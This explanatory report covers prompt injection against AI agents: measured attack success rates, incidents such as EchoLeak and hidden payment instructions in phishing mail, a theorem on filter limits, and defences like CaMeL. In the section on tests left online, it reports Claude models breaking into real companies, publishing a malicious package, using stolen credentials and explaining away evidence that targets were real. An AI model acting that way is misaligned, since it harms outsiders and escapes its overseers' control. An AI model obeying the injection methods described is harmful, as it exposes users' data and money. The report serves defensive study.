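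So more than three quarters of the commands the model issued never ran on the machine. This is somewhat reassuring, but clumsy software was part of the reason, and better agents may run more of the commands. In some successful cases, the agent ran the malicious command and then finished the user's task.

The attackers in this test had big advantages. They trained each image on the same model it was tested against, which requires access to the model's internals, and they fixed the image's position on the page. Every harmless task also had the agent open a terminal, the window for typing commands, so the attack needed few further steps. The 20.3% therefore applies to small open models under conditions that favoured the attacker, and the main experiments did not test whether an image trained on one model works on another.

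Recent commercial models resist much better. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which the security firm Gray Swan had collected through public competitions. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% with 15. Most of the successes came in tasks where the agent operated a screen. The 15-try rate for those tasks was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. The best model from another company had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is uneven because Claude ran with some of its blocking filters on and Anthropic did not know what safeguards the other models had.

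These attacks were also not made for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on several models, and Anthropic warns that a fixed collection can give false confidence. Attackers succeed more often when they keep trying. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a screen-based system. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

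Results for browser agents vary just as widely. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment, and 1.4% with its newest safeguards. VentureBeat reported 31% for the later Opus 4.8 before safeguards. The two tests may not have used equally strong attackers, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model got worse. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios are typical of real attacks, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

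A low attack success rate protects one user more than it protects a population. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the attacker could expect one of those emails to work.

None of these tests includes sound, so they give no rate for instructions in a phone call, a voice message or a video's soundtrack.

### EchoLeak

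EchoLeak, the best-documented flaw in a deployed product, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and documents. The research group Aim Labs found and named it. An attacker could email an employee and make Copilot send internal information to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past several defences in turn. The email evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. Copilot's software removed links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click a link, so the attack used an image, which a browser fetches automatically from an address that can contain data. A rule on the page restricted where images could come from, but the request went through a Microsoft address on the approved list.

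EchoLeak therefore met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. It sent the data out in a permitted, ordinary web request. No one watching the screen would have seen an instruction arrive or data leave.

Microsoft says the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network", according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The entry, dated 11 June 2025, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

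It is unclear from the one-line description whether Microsoft changed the classifier, the link filter or the list of approved addresses. Fixing any one of these would stop this attack, but Copilot would still read strangers' mail alongside company secrets. GCVE's vulnerability database classifies the flaw as injection, a category that also includes SQL injection. David C's objection to comparing prompt injection to SQL injection applies here, because Microsoft could repair only the software around the model.

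### Browser agents and Grok in 2026

A browser normally stops one website from reading another site's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent that can read every open page and acts for the user can get around this rule. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an instruction in one page's content could make the agent read any data it had access to on another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

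In June the security firm LayerX reported that it had fooled six AI browser tools by presenting its request as part of a game with made-up rules. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six leaked data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaked data included login credentials and that the tools included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. The attack needed no hidden pixels or invisible text, so a person looking at the page could have read it.

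Two later disclosures concerned browser extensions, the small programs that users add to a browser. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July finding by the firm Manifold Security that another extension could trigger some built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, by faking a user's click. The agent could then be made to read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed it to act without asking, this happened silently. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

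These extension attacks are less alarming than an attack that arrives in a stranger's email, because the victim must already have installed something malicious. The extension uses a fake click to exploit the agent's permissions, which makes the agent a classic confused deputy. This isn't prompt injection, so filtering page text for suspicious wording would not have caught it.

*Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes tests in which asking xAI's assistant Grok to summarise a malicious web page was enough to expose the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The page contained an encrypted instruction, which Grok decrypted with its own code tool. Checks on the incoming text could not read the instruction because it was encrypted. The researchers told xAI about the flaw in June, and in August they were still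 withholding details because the company had not acted. A related attack made Google's Gemini produce content that it normally refuses. Google had made improvements but had not fully fixed the flaw.

All of these findings come from researchers' demonstrations, which show what an attacker could have taken from a user but not whether anyone did. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, though the Washington study comes from a university.

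### Instructions on live websites and in phishing mail

Criminals have also begun to write web pages aimed at AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July 2026, both on live websites. One site posed as documentation for a programming library, and hidden text on it told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat it as the genuine site. Neither campaign tried to extract secrets, so a defence designed only to prevent leaks would have missed both.

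Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 language models, and four made the payment. Two rated the imitation site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real site to compare it with. These tests were sandboxed, so they don't show how many real victims there were.

In October the security company Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at a person and an AI assistant at once. The visible message carried a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen credentials or malware. Hidden text could make an assistant present the message as genuine or urgent in its summary of the inbox. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). In another Barracuda example, which is close to Gligor's cheque printer, an invoice email had hidden text telling the assistant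 to add a priority task that changed a supplier's payment details, so that an employee might wire money to the attacker.

No single vendor can patch these cases, because the attacker controls the website or the email. Barracuda recommends removing hidden elements before a model reads the content and having a person approve payments and changes to supplier details. Human approval works only if the person checks the details against a source other than the assistant's summary.

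Some instructions to AI readers are harmless. Saxton found two in ordinary sources that autumn, including an instruction in a company's technical documentation for any AI to fetch an index file first. A filter that blocked every sentence addressed to a machine would also block harmless instructions like these.

### Tests that were online by mistake

Isolation can also fail because somebody leaves a connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environments were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the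 outside partner that built them, and neither company had noticed.

In these cases, the models were doing their assigned tasks without any planted instructions, and the missing barrier let their attacks reach outsiders. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

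The episode also shows how hard it is to audit a channel that nobody believes exists. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incidents it found dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected anything. The review also missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. In September it reported finding no others of similar severity.

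Gligor's methods would not have helped, because they are meant for finding ways around a barrier that is in place. Here the route out was an ordinary network connection, and simply trying to reach an outside address before each test could have exposed it. Anthropic listed such checks and live monitoring among the measures that might have prevented the incidents. It had also turned off its usual safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do, so isolation was the main protection left.

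The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so the incident was not a failure of isolation.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

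Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. It also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

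## Can a filter recognise every hidden instruction?

Nobody has built a filter that recognises every hidden instruction. A 2025 theorem shows that in some cases no filter can, if it runs much faster than the model it protects. The theorem concerns specially built models, so it can't predict how often an ordinary attack works. In tests published in 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from zero to nine in ten and depended at least as much on the attacker as on the model.

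### Screening the text and training the model

An agent's filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories. When the agent opens a web page or an email, the classifier first scores how likely the content is to contain a planted instruction. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks or flags the content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In auto mode, another classifier also checks the agent's next action.

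A filter's threshold is hard to set because attacks are rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. Out of a million pages, it catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99 alarms in 100 are false. The owner will probably raise the threshold to reduce the alarms, which will let more attacks through. Lists of forbidden phrases work even less well, and David C warns against them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

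The other defence changes the model itself. Developers train it on examples to rank instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's request, while text from web pages and tools counts only as information. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy.

An operating system can enforce a ranking like this because it records a file's owner separately from the file's contents, and nothing written in the file can change the owner. A language model receives everything in a single stream, and the markers that show where each source begins, if there are any, are tokens like the rest. Training on examples makes the model less likely to act on text marked as data, but an email unlike those examples may still make the attacker's chosen action likely. Marking the data clearly helps, according to Microsoft research that David C cites.

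The weakness shows in scores for attacks hidden in text that the agent fetches. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for its model GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99% robustness against direct attempts to override the hierarchy and 97.13% against indirect ones. If these are shares of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 worked, compared with one direct attack in 10,000.

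### A limit on fast filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a filter outside the model could catch every harmful prompt, even in principle. Their filter may learn from real data and from trying prompts on the model, but once in use it has no access to the model's inner workings. It must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

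The theorem needs an assumption from cryptography, that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle takes moments to set, but solving it takes a long, predetermined amount of computing, however many processors work on it at once. Now take any language model M and any source G of innocent prompts that is varied enough. Under the assumption, there exist another model M′ and a source G′ of harmful prompts such that M′ responds to prompts from G′ almost exactly as M responds to plain harmful requests. On nearly all innocent prompts, M′ behaves just like M. And for every filter F that runs much faster than M′,

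| Pr[F passes a prompt from G] − Pr[F passes a prompt from G′] | ≤ δ

where δ is a small number that shrinks as the cryptography gets stronger. A filter that passes 99% of the innocent prompts therefore passes nearly 99% of the harmful ones. Better training data would not help, because the bound holds for every filter within the time limit.

The formal version defines "much faster" exactly. If M takes about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take well under a million for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model, because a tenth of t eventually outgrows t^ε.

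Ball and colleagues had in mind users who want forbidden answers, but the statement applies no matter who wrote the prompt, including when a stranger's email is part of an agent's prompt.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof shows that a model like M′ exists, but not that Claude or GPT-6 is one. Ball and colleagues concede that their model's behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that contrived flaws tend to become real, and cite Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, where a weakness that had looked like a theoretical edge case cost over $60 million in 2016. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but one precedent is little evidence of how likely this flaw is to appear in real models.

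The closest real case so far is the encrypted instruction that got past the checks on Grok's input, and Grok's developers had not built the model to cooperate with attackers.

The theorem also does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues think such a filter defeats its own purpose, because the filter itself would have to be made safe, and one might as well then use it in place of the model. This objection is strong when the model itself is untrusted, but weaker for prompt injection, where the owner usually trusts the model well enough and worries about the text. A second copy of the same model, with no tools and able only to answer yes or no, could read each email. An attacker might fool this copy too, but would have to fool both.

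Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* raises the more practical objection that a guardrail as powerful as the model makes every prompt slower and more expensive. It also says researchers have proven that guardrails "will always be vulnerable", a claim that goes well beyond what this theorem proves.

Some of the paper's other results cover stronger filters, but under more unusual conditions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, as a model with a deliberate back door would, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can pick out the harmful prompts. Another theorem shows that filters that check the model's answers can fail even if they run for longer than the model. It applies where nobody can easily tell from an answer whether it is harmful, as with a complicated business plan. Harm is easier to recognise when an agent emails a password to a stranger.

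None of this gives a success rate for ordinary attacks, which have to be measured.

### What the tests measure

The figures below are for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November. An attempt is one try at making the agent obey a planted instruction, and a scenario counts as breached if any attempt on it succeeds.

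| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios breached, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
| Desktop | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

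The safeguards were probes for coding and desktop tasks, and probes plus the check on actions for the browser. The coding and desktop tests used Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks by trial and error. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them against Fable 5.1, so the zero in the last row comes from attacks that nobody had adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

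The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios. The only difference is that Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The success rate against Claude Opus 5 rose even more, from 2.68% of attempts to 90.93% without safeguards. In July, Anthropic had said that injection resistance was the area of agent safety where Opus 5 improved most on Opus 4.8, which may well be true for the attacks it used then. But a success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, so a low one may only mean that nobody has yet trained a good enough attacker.

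Comparisons between surfaces, the kinds of environment an agent works in, need the same caution, because no surface has stayed safe across all these tests. VentureBeat reported in February that every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, while screen-based tasks were its weak point. Screen-based tasks were also the weakest for Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks, but against Shade, coding was by far the easiest target.

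One of Anthropic's own filters contributed to the poor coding results. Fable 5.1 comes with a classifier that stops people from using it to hack, and when the classifier triggers, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and resisted every attack. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted those too. But the results show that a filter against one kind of misuse can route an injection to a weaker model.

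Letting the model reason before it acts seems to help on some tasks. In desktop tasks, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. In the harder coding test, they succeeded slightly more often with reasoning on.

Results from outside tests also change as testers add attacks. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, which the company built with the British and American government AI testing bodies. By September the figure was 4.8%. Between the two results, Anthropic included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and began counting answers from fallback models. The strongest model from another company in the September round was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

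Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model, has resisted nearly all published attacks. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, is the only benchmark with a successful attack on Carbon. PromptArmor also reports successful attacks on leading models from every other provider.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

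1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts and a 63% chance in a thousand. Even odds take 693 attempts, compared with 69 if the success rate is 1%. Cutting the rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which takes little extra effort if a program writes and sends the emails.

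Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 2.64% success rate over ten attempts per scenario would have breached about 26 of the 110 scenarios in the browser test without safeguards. The attackers breached ten. They succeeded in 29 of their 100 attempts on those ten scenarios and in none of their attempts on the other hundred, so the 2.64% average describes neither group. An attacker who finds a weak scenario needs three or four tries on average, while one who picks a strong scenario may never succeed.

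For the same reason, a filter can look more effective when measured per attempt than per scenario. Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut the success rate by more than three quarters, but the number of breached scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. The attacker needed about eight attempts per success instead of about two, but one success is often enough with a planted instruction.

One success in a thousand inboxes, at a rate of 0.1%, is also only an average. If all thousand people use the same model and settings, the successes may cluster, so that most such emails fail everywhere but an occasional one works on a large share of the inboxes.

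### Whether anyone expects a complete solution

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. In his post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, he tells organisations to treat it as a risk that remains whatever products they buy, and to be wary of any vendor who claims to stop it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

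Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities and publishes falling rates of successful attacks. It also describes the attack surface of browser agents as vast, since every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an instruction. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in July's browser tests, but in September Anthropic reported that attacks on the model succeeded in 7 of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

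These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "solved" can mean a guarantee or a very low failure rate. David C's argument is about guarantees. A model that handles commands and data in the same way cannot be guaranteed to keep them apart, but it may still confuse them only rarely. A human clerk reads the boss's orders and a stranger's letter in the same way, and mostly knows which to obey. Clerks also fall for fraud, so firms limit what one clerk can sign.

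### When a low rate is good enough

A low attack success rate is very useful to a user whom nobody is targeting. Suppose an agent reads 50 pages by strangers every day, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. The user can expect about one successful attack every 55 years. If the attack merely spoils a summary, few people would give up much to reduce the risk further.

An attacker who wants this particular user's files might send 20 carefully written emails a day. With the same filter and the same 1% success rate per attempt, the attacker can expect to succeed within a week.

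Real attackers may succeed less often than this. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who practises on the scenarios and gets up to 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up the agent, and every failure increases their risk of detection. Anthropic also checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

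The point about detection holds only if someone is monitoring the agent. David C recommends logging the agent's tool calls and investigating any that fail, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. But an attacker who can rent the same agent can do much of that refining in private, and the target's logs will show only the finished version.

The damage one successful attack can do matters as much as how often attacks succeed. Occasional errors are tolerable in an assistant that summarises public web pages, but one false change to a supplier's bank details could cost more than an assistant saves in years. David C writes that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. For other systems, he relies mainly on limiting what the model can do if an attack succeeds, and he credits researchers at Google and ETH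 Zurich with one of the first major publications on designing agents this way.

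## Can an agent be built so that hidden instructions cannot steer it?

An agent can be built so that hidden instructions cannot steer its choice of actions, if it can plan the task before it reads anything untrusted. One model writes the plan from the user's request alone, and another reads the emails, web pages or screens but cannot act. An instruction hidden in an email then can't add a step to the plan. It can still corrupt the information that the planned steps use, and some useful tasks can't be planned in advance.

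### Paying an invoice with one model or two

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice from a supplier called Acme and pay it. An ordinary agent works in a loop. The model outputs a request to search the mailbox, the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model selects its next action based on everything in that input. If the invoice email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, that instruction is now part of the input and can influence the next action. The agent has a tool for sending mail, so only the model's training and any filters the owner has installed protect against this.

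A separated agent splits the work. The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and a list of tools but no emails. It writes the whole plan before anything runs, and the plan might look like this:

```
email   = search_mail("latest invoice from Acme")
invoice = ask_reader("Find the amount and account number", email)
pay(account = invoice.account, amount = invoice.amount)
```

The reader is a second language model with no tools. It receives the email and the question and returns an amount and an account number. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the three lines in order. It stores the email and the reader's answer under the names used in the plan and never shows their contents to the planner.

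The hidden instruction now reaches only the reader. Even if the reader follows the instruction, it can't send anything, and the plan has no step that sends mail.

The account number can still be wrong. If a fraudster wrote the invoice, or if hidden text makes the reader return a different number, the agent follows the user's plan exactly and pays the fraudster. Gligor's accounts-payable program and Barracuda's invoice email had the same weakness, and exploiting it requires no extra action.

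A stricter design limits what the reader can return. Willison describes an agent that looks for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate reader checks each file and answers only yes or no. Instructions hidden in a file can get that file sent to accounting, but they can't affect the answer about any other file.

### From Willison's proposal to CaMeL

The idea of separating the two models comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). He called the planner "privileged" and the reader "quarantined", and warned builders that the reader might "go rogue at any moment". His main rule was that text from the reader must never reach the planner. He allowed an exception for answers chosen from a fixed list, because ordinary software can check that the answer is on the list. Such an answer carries too few bits to spell out a new instruction,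 though it can still influence what the planner does next.

Willison thought his own solution was "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and if a single programming mistake lets email text through to the planner, the protection is lost. Even without such a mistake, the reader's summary of an email appears on the user's screen, and a malicious summary could persuade the user to copy private data into a stranger's website.

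In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published a more developed version, CaMeL, in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The paper illustrates the problem with the account number using a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document, when Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the planned email then delivers the document to the attacker.

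Willison (2025) explains the remedy in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL's planner writes its plan in a restricted version of the Python programming language, and the interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. A rule can then block an email or payment whose recipient came from an untrusted source, or require the user's approval. In the Acme example, the interpreter would pause before paying unless the account was already on a list of known payees. The labels also help protect private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that without them, a reader can copy the user's private notes into a reply that was already part of the plan.

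Someone has to write and update these rules, and strict rules produce the frequent approval requests that people click through. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged both problems and wrote that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

Separating the planner from the reader also helps keep the user's emails secret. Planning takes a powerful model, but reading is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer can do it. The company that hosts the planner then sees the request but not the emails. This partly meets Lampson's transitivity rule, because the user has to trust the outside company with less.

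### What control-flow integrity guarantees

Control-flow integrity is the guarantee that an agent performs only actions laid down in a plan made from trusted input. To state it exactly, let u be the user's request and e everything untrusted that the agent meets while working. The planner turns u into a plan P(u). The plan's branches allow a certain set of action sequences, Paths(P(u)), including sequences that stop early because of an error. Then

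actions(u, e) ∈ Paths(P(u)) for every e

An attacker who controls e may influence which path the agent takes and which values it uses, but can't create a new path. If the plan has no branches, the attacker can't change the order of actions and can at most make the agent stop partway.

Filters can't offer a guarantee that holds "for every e", because their results depend on the attacker, as the coding tests on Claude Fable 5.1 showed. Better wording doesn't help an attacker break control-flow integrity, because the guarantee already assumes that the reader follows the attacker's instructions completely. The guarantee does depend on correct interpreter software and on a planner that receives nothing an attacker has written. It also doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

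*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google and several universities and companies, compares separating instructions from data to a protection in modern operating systems, which let a program write to a region of memory or execute it, but not both. This prevents an attacker from sending in data and having the machine run it as code. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. An agent with a fixed plan has a similar weakness, because an attacker who can't add actions may still be able to misuse the planned ones. The paper gives the example of harmful data in the values passed to a tool.

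### CaMeL on AgentDojo

Most tests of such designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a workplace, a Slack messaging account, a travel service and a bank. An agent has to complete 97 ordinary tasks using tools with fixed meanings, such as one that sends an email. Recent versions also include 35 attack goals. The benchmark plants an injection in something the agent reads, then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

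CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, also reports much better security than several simpler defences, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks.

Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but found a larger drop in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The comparison required changes to CaMeL's code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. But *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results across five models, with CaMeL completing between 26% and 53% of tasks and at most 1.8% of attacks succeeding.

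A success rate slightly above zero doesn't contradict the guarantee. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the attacker's goal is achieved, which can happen when a planned payment is made with the wrong account number.

### Planning for an unseen screen

An agent that operates a computer through its screen seems to be the worst case for this design. It normally takes a screenshot before every step, because it can't otherwise know where a button is or whether a pop-up has covered it. Under this design, the planner isn't allowed to see the screen, so it has to anticipate everything that might appear there.

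In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have a planner write every branch in advance. While the plan runs, the reader, a model that can process images, answers questions about the screen. Suppose the user wants the monthly weather forecast for Manchester. The planner doesn't know whether a browser is open, so the plan starts by having the reader describe the screen. Another call to a reader checks whether the description matches an expected state, such as "a weather site is open", and the interpreter uses the result to choose a branch. The reader then finds the position of the search box, and the interpreter clicks there. If the screen doesn't change, the interpreter tries another action from the plan.

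Plans of this kind are much longer than plans for AgentDojo.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. The approach works because screens are more predictable than they look. Cookie banners, closed browsers and missed clicks recur across tasks, so Foerster and colleagues put standard ways of handling them into the planner's instructions. A separated agent built on UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts with generic instructions and 35 with the new method.

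The main test used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. According to the study's summary, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, in one attempt of at most 15 steps. With the separation, the agent solved 62 of them (57%) when it had five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) when it had one.

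The higher figure is realistic only if something can recognise which of the five attempts worked and the failed attempts do no harm. The second condition is reasonable on a benchmark, where every attempt starts afresh, but a failed attempt in a real mailbox may already have deleted or sent something.

The study also reports a relative improvement of up to 19% for small open models. UI-TARS alone scored 24.4% on OSWorld with one attempt at each task, while the separated version scored 29.0% with three. With only one attempt, the separated version scored about 22% according to the study's figures, slightly below UI-TARS alone.

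Much of the remaining performance depends on the planner. On a set of 60 tasks, agents with three very different screen models all completed between 65% and 68% within five attempts. When the researchers kept the screen model the same and changed the planner, agents completed between 4 and 12 of 17 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5 the best. These models date from 2025. Newer planners probably do better, since the weaker ones failed by leaving out fallbacks and using poor strategies for complicated programs.

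The separated agent processed 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected one, a moderate increase. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a related design in which the planner writes one step at a time without seeing the results of previous steps. It completed about as many tasks within five attempts but used almost 30 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because the planner reprocessed the whole history at every step. To make Fides usable on a screen, they had to show the planner the answers to some yes/no questions. Enough answers could reveal everything on the screen to the planner, so they capped the number of calls.

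On a screen, as elsewhere, the guarantee is only that the agent takes no action outside the plan. The reader may still describe the screen incorrectly, and a false reading can determine which planned branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues tried having other models check the readings. Depending on the type of check, they caught five or six of ten test attacks and raised false alarms on three or four of 17 harmless tasks.

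The guarantee also protects less on a screen than in AgentDojo. A plan with four yes/no branches and no loops allows at most 16 paths. A loop-free plan with 40 branches allows from 41 paths, if the branches are nested, to about a trillion, if they follow one another. The planned actions are also less specific. A planned call to an email tool shows in advance that the agent will send an email, whereas a planned click at whatever position the reader returns might log in, delete a file or open another site. This makes it hard to write CaMeL's kind of rule for a click, and Foerster and colleagues left such rules out.

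The plan still limits the damage considerably. An attacker can generally make the agent transfer money only if the task already includes a payment. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that already reads something and later sends something, and has to corrupt both steps. Neither attack is available when the agent is only looking up the weather.

### Agents that remember

An agent that keeps notes between requests breaks Lampson's rule against memory, and the notes can carry an attack from one request to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), which presents a design for persistent agents, illustrates the danger with another invoice. On Monday a user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the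 software gives Tuesday's planner the stored invoice to clarify the request, the planner reads the attacker's instruction and the separation fails.

SPA stores each result as contents, a security label and a description. The planner that requested the result writes the description before the agent has read anything, so an attacker can't put text into it. Tuesday's planner receives a description such as "details of the Acme invoice" and writes a plan to retrieve that item. The interpreter fetches the contents only when the plan runs, and the label comes with them, so a value untrusted on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.

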